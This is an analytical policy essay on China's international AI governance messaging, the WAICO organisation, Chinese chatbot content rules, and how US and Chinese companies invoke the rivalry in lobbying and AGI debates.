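Xi launched the Global AI Governance Initiative, the founding text of China's message about AI to other countries, in October 2023 at a Beijing forum for countries in his Belt and Road infrastructure programme. The US government had tightened its chip controls the day before. Chinese officials must have drafted the Initiative earlier, but they already had a year of controls to respond to. China (2025) reproduced the Initiative alongside later texts in a submission to a UN commission. In the Initiative, Beijing claims "equal rights to develop and use AI" for all countries,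 whatever their size, strength or "social system", a term that protects one-party states. Beijing also opposes exclusive groups and "unilateral coercive measures", a phrase aimed mainly at American export controls. In the same text, it asks for risk-based testing, AI that stays under human control, and caution from major powers in military uses.

In 2024 the Chinese government shifted its emphasis to capacity-building, which means helping poorer countries gain the skills, computing power and models to use AI. On 1 July the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on the subject by consensus, with American support. In September Beijing published an action plan that offered joint laboratories, cooperation on data in more languages, and ten training programmes by the end of 2025. Such offers are inexpensive and hard to object to. Governments that accept training give up nothing obvious,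 and their officials learn about AI from Chinese teachers.

China's offers to developing countries remain small relative to their needs. In his July speech, Xi promised them 5,000 training places over five years. Shared equally, that is about seven a year for each of the 134 members of the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN. He also promised regional centres for applying AI, and an AI weather-warning system called MAZU for 30 countries. He did not promise chips, which many poorer countries lack most. China cannot easily spare chips while American controls limit its own supply.

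Premier Li Qiang presented the Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, three days after the White House published *Winning the Race*. The Chinese preamble puns on *tongzhou gongji*, an idiom about people in the same boat helping each other across a river, by replacing the boat with a globe. The 13 points that follow cover electricity, computing power, data, standards and open-source communities, with the governance of *anquan* risks in tenth place. The tenth point includes sharing threat information and building emergency mechanisms, which is close to the purpose of the incident channel that the two governments agreed on 14 months later. The plan also limits what it means by openness. Its fifth point seeks the open flow of "non-sensitive" technical resources, and Beijing presumably decides which Chinese resources are sensitive.

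At home, officials talk mostly about using AI. In August 2025 the State Council set targets for the AI+ Initiative, a programme to put AI into most parts of the economy and public services. New smart devices, AI agents and similar applications are meant to reach more than 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, mentions general AI only briefly, as a path to explore. Party leaders had used stronger, more competitive language in their October 2025 recommendations for the plan, calling on the country to seize the "commanding heights" of AI applications in industry. But they were referring to factories and services rather than to building a system that would permanently decide the competition.

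Xi's speech in July 2026 was the first by a Chinese head of state at the Shanghai conference, according to Varga. He made four points, on openness, risk, respect for different civilisations and global governance. On risk, he asked for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control. He returned to risk at the end, saying in the Chinese text, *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话（全文）* (2026), that the faster AI develops, the more promptly governments must improve their measures against loss of control.

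### Chinese originals and English versions

Beijing publishes official English translations of most of these texts, and the two versions differ in small ways.

| Text | Chinese | Closer English | Official English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiative, 2023 | 安全性 | safety or security | "secure" |
| Shanghai Declaration, 2024 | 安全性 | safety or security | "safety" |
| Initiative, 2023 | 恶意阻挠 | maliciously obstruct | "obstruct" |
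| Initiative, 2023 | 社会安全 | public safety and order | "social security" |
| Xi's speech, 2026 | 发展和安全并重 | equal weight on development and *anquan* | "great emphasis on safety and security" |
| Xi's speech, 2026 | 安全、可靠、可控 | *anquan*, reliable, controllable | "safe, secure and controllable" |

Some of these translation choices are probably accidental. The 2024 conference's Shanghai Declaration uses the same four qualities for AI as the 2023 Initiative, but the first is translated as "secure" in one English text and "safety" in the other. Someone comparing only the translations might wrongly infer a change of policy. "Social security" is a poor translation that makes a phrase about public order sound like one about pensions.

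Two differences between the Chinese and English versions affect the meaning more. In the Chinese Initiative, Beijing twice accuses unnamed countries of acting "maliciously", once for obstructing other countries' AI development and once for cutting supply chains. The translators left the word out both times. In the Chinese version of the 2026 speech, Xi said that China always gives equal weight to development and *anquan*, but the English version mentions only a "great emphasis on safety and security". The translators knew the usual rendering, since the English Initiative has "equal emphasis on development and security". The English sounds milder than the Chinese in the first case and more safety-minded in the second.

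### A world organisation in Shanghai

On 16 July 2026, the day before Xi's speech, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai. Li had proposed the organization a year earlier. China's state broadcaster reported that eight more governments, including those of Vietnam, Iran, Tanzania and Georgia, had signed by the end of July. In November the Foreign Ministry counted 38 founding members.

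Magliveras (2026), a Greek professor of international law, analyzes the agreement article by article. It limits WAICO to civilian AI. WAICO's purposes include widening access to AI and working collectively on its risks. Its functions include aligning members' rules and technical standards, encouraging open-source development and running a platform to match supply with demand. The platform sounds like trade promotion, which would benefit a country with many AI products to sell. Members will pay according to the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for postal services, and WAICO may also accept money from companies and individuals if its Council approves.

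Formally, the organisation is as equal as Chinese officials say. The Council decides by consensus or, if that fails, by two-thirds of the members present and voting, and Magliveras describes no veto for the host. If all 38 founders joined and only the minimum of 26 attended, 18 votes would be enough to pass a decision, even without China's.

The WAICO agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, and a Council of three would need only two members present for a quorum. Magliveras warns that WAICO could then become a bilateral arrangement, which would defeat its purpose. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, approved the agreement on 6 November, making China the first country to ratify it.

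WAICO also fits awkwardly with Beijing's insistence on the UN. In September 2024 Foreign Minister Wang Yi told a meeting on capacity-building that there was only one international system, with the UN at its core, and that AI governance belonged within the UN framework. Ten months later his government proposed an organisation outside the UN. Chinese officials can point out that WAICO's agreement commits it to convergence with the UN's work, and that UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. According to Xinhua, he called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 Initiative. Magliveras thinks the UN left a gap, because nobody there is drafting a treaty on AI, and that if WAICO produced binding rules, the UN could hardly ignore them.

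According to Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, some in Washington see WAICO as an answer to Pax Silica, an American-led partnership to secure supply chains for chips and AI. The dates don't support the idea that it began as one, since Li proposed WAICO in July 2025 and the United States launched Pax Silica that December. Even so, the two are becoming rival groups. Varga notes that their memberships hardly overlap and that no G7 country signed the WAICO agreement.

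### 794 speeches and a broadcaster

*Framing AI at the UN* (Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło, 2026) measures how Chinese diplomats talk about AI. It uses 794 Chinese-language speeches from 2024 and 2025, collected from the website of China's mission to the UN. The study labels passages by theme, such as development, governance or security, and counts how often two themes appear in the same passage.

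AI accounted for 322 labelled passages, under 4 per cent of the total. It overlapped with development 165 times, with governance 121 times and with security 54 times. It overlapped with "hegemony and the West" only seven times, or eight when the researchers added mentions of the United States. They conclude that Chinese diplomats, at least at the UN, largely avoid presenting AI as part of great-power rivalry.

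The researchers give several totals for the hegemony category, so its exact size is uncertain, but it overlaps so little with AI that this probably doesn't change the result. The count may also miss criticism that doesn't name its target. Wang said in 2024 that AI must not become a tool for "maintaining hegemony", and Chinese diplomats often attack "small circles" of countries, knowing their listeners will understand which ones they mean. In their pilot study, Lambach and colleagues found the same habit of unnamed criticism in Chinese planning documents.

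The researchers also found that the speeches omit China's use of AI for surveillance and algorithmic control at home, and barely address how anyone would enforce the principles they recommend. Terms such as "fairness" and "people-centred" recur without definitions. The researchers call this ambiguity deliberate, because it lets Beijing gather supporters without making commitments it might have to keep.

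That explanation is plausible, but the speeches can't prove intent, and the study doesn't compare China with another country. American diplomats don't usually bring up their own government's surveillance at the UN either. The researchers also list data governance among the omissions. This is true of Chinese practice but less true of principles, because Beijing's 2023 Initiative and the 2024 Shanghai Declaration both discuss privacy and data security. The lack of detail on enforcement matters more for cooperation, because a partner can't check whether a government is keeping an undefined promise.

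*On the use of pride, hope and fear* (van Noort, 2022) examines how CGTN, China's state broadcaster for foreign audiences, used those three emotions in its digital coverage of AI, and what purpose they served in China's narratives. It treats the coverage as an effort to give foreigners a shared understanding of China's actions and image in AI development. Emotions are useful for this because viewers may remember how they felt about China long after they forget a policy.

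Pride, hope and fear all appear in Xi's 2026 speech. He showed pride when he called Chinese smart manufacturing a "shining hallmark" of modernisation, offered hope to countries that would receive training and weather warnings, and raised the fear of being left behind again. Van Noort's study predates ChatGPT and examines how a broadcaster projected a story rather than how viewers received it. CGTN may also vary its message by region. Theseira's *China's Strategic Narratives About AI on YouTube* compares the broadcaster's communication aimed at Europe with that aimed elsewhere.

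### *Anquan* at home

For Chinese officials, *anquan* also includes political stability and control of information. In 2014, Xi introduced a doctrine of "comprehensive national security" that covers the economy, culture, technology and much else. Its foundation is political security, which means, above all, the rule of the Communist Party.

In its 2017 plan, the State Council applied this thinking to AI. It expected AI to help officials detect changes in what groups of people think and feel, and called AI's role in maintaining social stability "irreplaceable". Foreign audiences rarely hear about this intended use of AI.

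The same idea shapes the rules for chatbots. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to uphold "core socialist values", and services that can influence public opinion must pass an *anquan* assessment. A technical document from February 2024 explains how companies should test for this. It lists 31 risks, starting with threats to socialist values, such as inciting people to subvert the state, followed by others such as discrimination, privacy violations and unreliable answers. Developers should prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers should be acceptable. They also need a separate set of questions that the model should not answer, of which it must refuse at least 95 per cent.

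For a Chinese regulator, a chatbot has an *anquan* (safety or security) problem if it gives a frank account of the 1989 Tiananmen protests or explains how to build a bomb. An American official who hears that Chinese models undergo strict safety testing might think only of the bomb instructions. The tests show that the Chinese government can make companies examine their models before release, which the US government has mostly left to voluntary agreements. But a high pass rate is weak evidence of whether a model would help with a cyberattack.

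Because China censors speech at home, Xi's third point, on respect for civilisations, also has a second meaning. Small countries have good reason to worry that foreign models will ignore their languages and history, but Varga argues that the same principle allows a government to present censorship as cultural protection. Both motives can exist in the same country, and Xi's wording does not distinguish between a ministry that wants a model to speak the national language well and one that wants it to avoid discussing the opposition.

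### Equality and influence

Varga's larger criticism is that Beijing uses talk of equality to shape how other governments judge later disputes. Governments that accept this account will see Chinese training as solidarity and American export controls as exclusion, whatever the merits of either. He argues that institutions make the account last, as officials who trained in China join ministries and standards committees and engineers build Chinese assumptions about data and content into products. According to figures he cites from China's market regulator, Chinese bodies submitted 505 proposals to international standards organisations in 2025, across AI and several other fields.

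Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło similarly ask whether Beijing prefers the UN because it is inclusive or because it is a favourable venue. They note that developing countries have a majority in the UN, so a government that courts them gains by moving decisions there.

Beijing replies that the critics have interests of their own. People's Daily Online (2026), the website of the Communist Party's main newspaper, published a response in June 2026. Li Yan, who works on technology and cyber security at a Chinese state think tank, told the site that American politicians exaggerate the Chinese threat to justify containing China and to rally allies. Lu Chuanying of Tongji University said that lobbying groups were also protecting the market share of American companies. The article also describes practical help, such as a translation system for earthquake relief in Myanmar and early-warning systems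 for Djibouti and Mongolia. Zhang Linghan, a law professor, describes China's approach as a third option for countries that want neither the European nor the American model.

The reply is partly a change of subject, since American self-interest doesn't show that China has none. One of the examples, a mining system in Thailand, looks like ordinary business. The stronger part of the defence is that the governments concerned can judge for themselves. Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, all large democracies, signed the WAICO agreement, and Varga accepts that many such countries will take what they can from both sides. Earthquake survivors also benefit if a translation system gets help to them sooner, whatever Beijing hoped to gain by supplying it.

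The criticism and the defence can both be true, as with most foreign aid, including American aid. The objection about influence would be stronger if Chinese help made countries dependent, as Beijing warns American AI could. Guo described independent development as the goal of capacity-building. A country that runs a Chinese model on its own computers, with engineers who can modify it, is closer to that goal than one that buys a complete system from a Chinese supplier and relies on the supplier for updates. Another test will come if WAICO's members ever vote for something Beijing dislikes.

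## How companies in both countries use the rivalry

Companies in both countries repeat their government's account of AI, often to support a request. American executives have warned that China will win if Washington regulates them, buys too little from them or restricts their exports. Chinese executives, like their government, talk more about sharing technology and ending dependence on foreigners. A company that profits from a claim has a reason to exaggerate it, but the claim may still be true, so the motive and the evidence need to be examined separately.

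### China as an argument against regulation

This use of China predates ChatGPT by several years. In April 2018 senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He called Chinese technology companies "a real strategic and competitive threat", as Transformer recounts, and said that unless American companies could innovate in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". He had also prepared to argue that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies, according to his notes for the hearing, which *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes.

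Zuckerberg had a point about facial recognition, since Chinese companies were among the leaders, partly because Chinese police bought so much of it. But a country may reasonably choose to fall behind in a technology if leading would mean accepting the same uses.

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, used the argument against SB 1047, a bill that California state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. The first version would have made developers test their most powerful models before release and determine that each one "lacks hazardous capabilities", according to Tech Policy Press. The firm paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI", Transformer reports. In a letter to Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued that SB 1047 would weaken the United States' position as the global leader in technology.

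OpenAI told Wiener that only the federal government should regulate frontier models because the implications for "U.S. competitiveness and national security" were so broad. Congress was not close to passing such a law, so a company could support regulation in principle without facing any.

Opponents of SB 1047 also made objections that did not depend on China. Google, Meta and OpenAI argued that lawmakers should regulate harmful uses of AI rather than its development, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). Critics told Fortune (2024) that the bill was vague and left developers afraid of liability for what customers did with their models. Wiener dismissed these objections and called the bill a "light touch, basic safety bill".

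The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected mainly that it singled out the largest models regardless of how they were used, and that it might give the public a false sense of security. Since China was not his main stated reason, it is hard to say how much the campaign's argument about China mattered.

In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took the argument into national elections by backing Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may spend unlimited sums on campaigns). Its mission includes opposing policies that "stifle innovation, enable China to gain global AI superiority" (WYSU, 2026). The group and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by April 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Its Republican arm ran an advertisement for Chris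 Gober, a congressional candidate, that praised his support for technology investment to "defeat China" (Texas Tribune, 2026). The advertisement did not mention AI, apparently because its makers thought that China would win more votes.

### Contracts and policy requests

Defence companies use the rivalry to argue for more government spending. Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, which supplies data and AI systems to armed forces, has said that either "we own AI" or China and Russia will. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, which prepares training data, told a House subcommittee that China was outspending the United States on AI three to one. The day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, Wang bought a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell the president that America "Must Win the AI War".

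Both companies have large Pentagon contracts. Transformer lists a deal worth $249 million for Scale in 2022 and contracts worth up to $10 billion for Palantir. The speeches didn't necessarily lead to these contracts, since Scale won its deal more than a year before Wang's testimony and the Pentagon had its own reasons to buy AI.

A clearer case of salesmanship dates from 2017, according to a New Yorker report retold by Transformer. Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars in public money so that his company could keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Transformer notes that the Chinese government has still made no concerted move to centralise computing power, as such a project would require.

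OpenAI's later requests were more detailed. In March 2025, when the White House invited suggestions for its AI Action Plan, OpenAI (2025) sent a 15-page submission with more than 30 references to China, mostly as the "PRC" or the "CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party). It cited China as a reason for each of its five main requests.

| What OpenAI wanted | How China came into it |
|---|---|
| Federal law that overrides state AI rules, with voluntary testing instead | States can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than Chinese ones |
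| Easier chip exports to friendly countries, and bans on Huawei chips | China will use infrastructure deals to spread its own AI |
| Freedom to train models on copyrighted works | Chinese developers will use the same works regardless |
| Public help with financing data centres and building power lines | Investors will otherwise fund projects that the CCP shapes |
| Faster government purchases of AI | China has ambitious targets for AI in its administration and military |

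Some of these reasons are better than others. A Chinese laboratory probably can ignore a Californian law more easily than OpenAI can. On copyright, OpenAI wrote that if Chinese developers could use all the data they liked and Americans had no "fair use" right to train on protected works, "the race for AI is effectively over". But American companies could pay for licences, which would add to their costs without ending American AI. The submission also divides the world outside China into a "Total Addressable Market" and a "Serviceable Addressable Market", terms used in investor pitches.

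Transformer calls "beating China" an "all-purpose catchphrase" for OpenAI's wish list. The description fits the five headings but fits the details less well, since many smaller requests, such as digitising government records, don't mention China. Meyer (2025), in *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules*, contrasted the requests with OpenAI's earlier calls for regulation. In May 2023, Altman had asked the Senate for an agency to license powerful models. The Action Plan later included several of OpenAI's requests, though Trump's officials already favoured most of them.

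In October 2025, OpenAI asked for help with electricity, pointing out that China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States only 51 (OpenAI, 2025). The gap is real, though citing it also served the company. The figures somewhat overstate China's advantage because much of its new capacity was solar, which produces well below its maximum over a full day.

### Opposite conclusions on chips

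Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Nvidia both say that the United States must stay ahead of China in AI, but Anthropic wants tight export controls to achieve this and Nvidia opposes them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it builds "powerful AI first". If such AI arrives soon, as he expects, even a few years of tight controls could be decisive. In a 2024 essay he described an "entente" of allied countries that would expand their AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to chips.

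Nvidia has called the controls "misguided" and said that America "wins" by "sharing our technologies with the world". Nvidia makes both chips and the software for programming them, so for Nvidia winning means that developers everywhere keep using its products, including Chinese developers who might otherwise switch to Huawei for good. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, went further in November 2025 and told the Financial Times that China would win the AI race, though he softened the remark within hours.

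Each company's position suits its business. Anthropic buys chips and competes with Chinese developers, so it gains if those developers have fewer chips. Nvidia sells chips, and new restrictions were expected to cost it $8 billion in sales in one quarter, according to a news report that Abiri cites. But Anthropic also gave up revenue in September 2025, when it stopped serving companies with majority Chinese owners. Its founders left OpenAI because the pace of progress alarmed them, and at that time they had no chip supply or market share to protect.

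The two companies would probably disagree even if neither had money at stake, because they differ on the same forecast that divides Trump's officials. OpenAI took a middle position in its March submission. It wanted to keep chips from China but drop the caps on sales to American allies.

### The "regulation sacrifice"

Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, argues that the race narrative not only wins favours for individual companies but also changes which policies governments think they can risk. In his account, officials and executives begin by describing AI as a contest that their country must win to be secure. Each month of extra speed then seems to matter more than any risk that a rule could reduce. Because rules take time to follow, supporting them looks unpatriotic, and people treat a question with several reasonable answers as a choice between survival and defeat.

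Governments then put off safeguards until they have a secure lead, a bargain Abiri calls the "Regulation Sacrifice" and summarizes as "win first, tidy up later". The rival government reasons the same way, so both countries end up with dangerous technology and little protection from it. International agreements shrink to voluntary principles because neither side wants limits that might bind it more than the other.

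Abiri says the bargain makes sense only if three assumptions hold, and he rejects all of them. The first is that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote on competing answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure. Abiri attributes the narrowing to cheaper methods, open research and the movement of researchers between companies and countries.

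These figures are good evidence that leads have been short, but weaker evidence about the future, because people who fear a decisive advantage expect gaps to widen once AI does much of the research itself. User votes can also hide large differences on long, difficult tasks. Abiri accepts that even a one-year lead might justify the bargain if it brought a decisive benefit.

He also denies that regulation slows companies much. British finance companies that tested products under a regulator's supervision found it easier to raise money, and American drug reviews became much faster after reforms in the 1990s. Neither example is strong evidence about frontier AI. The drug reviews sped up partly because companies began paying fees that funded more reviewers. This shows that a well-staffed regulator works faster, but it doesn't show that its reviews place no burden on companies.

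Abiri's most relevant evidence comes from China and supports both sides. In 2023, Baidu had to hold back its chatbot for about six months while regulators completed an assessment. Once officials and companies had learned the procedure, most leading Chinese models got through it within weeks.

The remaining assumption is that racing makes a country safer overall. Abiri argues that racing spreads the means for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and makes companies more likely to deploy AI that nobody can control. His argument is strongest for dangers that don't depend on who leads, since being ahead of China doesn't protect Americans from a terrorist with a stolen model. It does less to answer American officials' main fear, that the Chinese state will become permanently superior. Someone who thinks that outcome is likely and catastrophic may accept all the risks Abiri describes to avoid it.

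He finds a milder version of the bargain in Beijing. In July 2023 Chinese regulators dropped a blanket licensing requirement and an unrealistic accuracy rule from their draft measures on generative AI. They kept the security assessments and the demand for "core socialist values", so they eased the procedure without giving up political control.

### Rules that passed anyway

The race narrative does not always defeat regulation. In September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, a new AI safety bill by Wiener that makes large developers disclose how they guard against catastrophic harm, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Anthropic endorsed it and Meta called it a positive step, while the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet opposed it. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, that December.

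Unlike the first version of SB 1047, SB 53 does not require developers to determine that a model is safe before releasing it, and Wiener's narrower bill became law. The California Governor's Office (2025) announced it with a headline about "advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry", so the law's supporters also used the language of leadership.

In Washington, companies have mainly wanted Congress to stop states from regulating AI. Congress rejected limits on state AI laws twice in 2025 because members of both parties objected (NOTUS). The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove one such proposal from a budget bill, and many of the 99 regularly talk about beating China. A bipartisan draft in June 2026 combined a three-year block on state AI laws (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026) with twice-yearly federal audits of the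 leading laboratories. House Democrats rejected it within hours (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). By September, lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI but had no quick way to do it (McDaniel, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, 2026).

In the 2026 elections, Leading the Future faced a rival network, Public First, which wants stronger safeguards and has had substantial backing from Anthropic. The two spent more than $20 million on one Democratic primary in New York, where Leading the Future opposed Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First supported him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

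Leading the Future spent $4.8 million, its largest sum in a competitive race, supporting a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, but she also lost in November. Her Democratic opponent had called her "Data Center Darline". On the same night, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) likewise describes opposition to data centres as a factor in key races.

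The election results are weaker evidence about the China argument than the AI networks' spending might suggest. Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Most Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races lost. Still, many voters seem to have worried less about China than about a nearby data centre.

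Abiri's argument therefore needs some adjustment. The race narrative has probably helped to weaken and delay American rules, but lawmakers who accept it can still vote for regulation. Anthropic has for years warned about China while supporting safety laws.

### What Chinese executives say

Chinese companies do most of their lobbying out of public view. Abiri notes that because there are no open hearings, outsiders must infer Beijing's reasoning from official messages and successive drafts of rules. Executives' interviews and speeches help, but they are aimed partly at officials.

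Several of these executives want AGI, which the government's plans hardly mention. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that AGI was his company's goal. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, described AGI as a certainty and superintelligence as the real aim. Zhang Peng, the head of Zhipu, more cautiously predicted that month that AI might surpass people in some respects by 2030 but would fall well short in others. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI argued in January 2026 that abandoning AGI because of its risks would limit how far human civilisation could advance.

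The Chinese companies with these ambitions have much less funding than their American competitors. Transformer reports that Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

American executives tend to emphasise how close China is, whereas Chinese developers often emphasise how far behind they are. At the January event where Yang spoke, Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, said that the gap might be widening. Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, gave Chinese companies less than a 20 per cent chance of overtaking the American leaders within a few years. American companies can point to a close rival when they ask for support, and Chinese companies can point to a wide gap when they ask for chips. A wide gap also gives Washington less reason to restrict them. But Lin's estimate was bad publicity for his own products, which makes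 it somewhat more believable.

Liang's reasons for open release match the government's story. He told 36Kr that China should contribute to technical progress after years of benefiting from other countries' inventions, and that keeping a model closed would protect a company only briefly. He also said publishing work attracted talented people.

Open release also has commercial advantages that have less to do with sharing. A company short of chips can let customers run its models on their own computers, and foreigners who would not send data to a Chinese server may still download a Chinese model. Moonshot kept its early flagship models closed but released the weights of its K2 model in July 2025, six months after DeepSeek's success. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, writing in The Wire China, expect Beijing to keep supporting open models because they bring goodwill abroad and encourage developers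 to build on Chinese technology.

Beijing also influences these statements directly. Xi invited Liang to a meeting with leading entrepreneurs in February 2025. Soon afterwards, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had advised AI executives to avoid travelling to the United States. Liang hardly spoke in public for the rest of the year. Chinese companies could not campaign against the "core socialist values" test as Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against SB 1047, so their silence about the test does not indicate agreement.

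Chinese developers can still speak frankly about some risks. At a state-sponsored internet conference in November 2025, Chen Deli, a senior DeepSeek researcher, said he was pessimistic about AI's effect on society and that it might take over most jobs within 20 years. Unemployment worries the government too, which may make it safer to discuss than political misuse of AI.

### Safety commitments in China

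Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the 16 that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Two other Chinese companies, 01.AI and MiniMax, joined later. Signatories promised to publish a framework defining the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. The frameworks were due by the Paris summit in February 2025. In March, METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI, compared the published frameworks and found twelve, none from a Chinese company.

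Far more Chinese companies have signed a domestic pledge. In December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, agreed to commitments from the AI Industry Alliance, which has close ties to the industry ministry. They promised to set up safety teams, test models for dangerous behaviour before release, protect data and study the risks of frontier systems. Much of this resembles what American companies promised the Biden White House in 2023.

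The domestic pledge has no equivalent to the promise to stop at an intolerable level of risk. It may carry more weight in China than a voluntary pledge would in the United States, because companies know the ministry could turn it into a rule. But outsiders have few ways to check whether the signatories keep it.

In a September 2025 paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek's researchers reported that their R1 model became much less safe when users applied "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around its safeguards. They recommended that anyone offering the model as a service add separate controls. DeepSeek can add such controls to its own chatbot but cannot make people who download the model do the same.

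## Is there a race, and does talk of one create it?

Much of what American officials and companies say about the rivalry assumes that China's government is also trying to build the most advanced AI first. Specialists on China disagree about whether it is. Some add that the belief can do harm even if it is wrong, because two governments that each expect a race are likely to start one.

Almost everyone agrees that the two countries compete in AI. An article in American Affairs, a policy journal, calls Beijing's desire to lead "beyond dispute", but finds that Beijing measures success differently from Americans, who watch benchmark scores, data centres and forecasts of AGI. The dispute is over whether China is trying to build AGI before the United States does in order to gain a permanent advantage.

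Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the risks of frontier AI, argued against this claim in his paper "The Most Dangerous Fiction". He accepts some of the theory behind it, writing that a leader might plausibly reach a point where AI lets it keep its advantage indefinitely (quoted in Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). But he denies that China is acting on this theory, and concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026).

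### Evidence that Beijing has other aims

The terms "AGI" and "superintelligence" do not appear in the AI+ Initiative, according to Transformer. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a congressional committee in April that Chinese policymakers want a powerful general-purpose technology rather than AGI. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told Transformer that Communist Party leaders have long asked what AI can do for their economic, political and social goals over the next five years.

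China's government has good reason to want robots and factory software soon, whatever it thinks about AGI. VandeHei (2026) notes in *Inside China's mind on AI* that the country's population has shrunk for four years in a row, youth unemployment is about 19 per cent and demand at home is weak. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke reported in The Wire China in 2025 that most of Beijing's influential policy advisers did not expect AGI soon and thought current methods were probably not enough to reach it.

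Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, and describes Chinese developers as competing in other ways. VandeHei puts China's investment at a fraction of America's.

The best evidence on whether China is racing to build AGI is how Beijing has used its computing power. Advanced chips are scarce in China, and a government that expected the first country with AGI to dominate the century would presumably concentrate them in one or two laboratories. Neither Transformer nor Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found any sign of this. The clearest official proposal for such a project came from the United States. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025, *Against racing to AGI*).

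In April 2025 ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presented the argument as a debate between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic". The newsletter judged the Skeptic's case stronger, especially about the government, in a passage reproduced on LessWrong.

Transformer based its article on a paper Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so the two count as roughly one source, although Chan and Sheehan reach similar conclusions in their own work. Much of the evidence is also a lack of signs in public documents. The American government hid the original Manhattan Project for years, though a modern equivalent would need data centres and power lines that are much harder to hide.

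### Evidence that China is racing, or could start

The case that China is racing toward AGI has become stronger since that debate. It depends partly on the phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), which can mean either AGI or simply general-purpose AI. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* accepts the second meaning for the State Council's 2017 plan but not for the 2026 Five-Year Plan, which lists the concept separately from general-purpose large models. Officials would have had little reason to list both if they had meant only versatile software. A second article in The Wire China calls it a misconception that Beijing's interest in deployment shows China is not "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AGI is coming and will matter enormously.

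VandeHei counts 52 mentions of AI in the new plan, about five times as many as in the previous one, and a full chapter on computing power. The increase shows that AI has become a higher priority, but it is weak evidence about plans for AGI, since many of the mentions could be about hospitals and car factories.

Chinese companies are less ambiguous. The leaders of DeepSeek and Alibaba have named AGI as a goal. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). The same post quotes Tencent's chief AI scientist calling recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that these companies expect AGI but do not yet take superintelligence seriously. Many Chinese scientists also imagine a different route to AGI. According to Transformer, Zhu Songchun,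 who runs a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, both think AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world.

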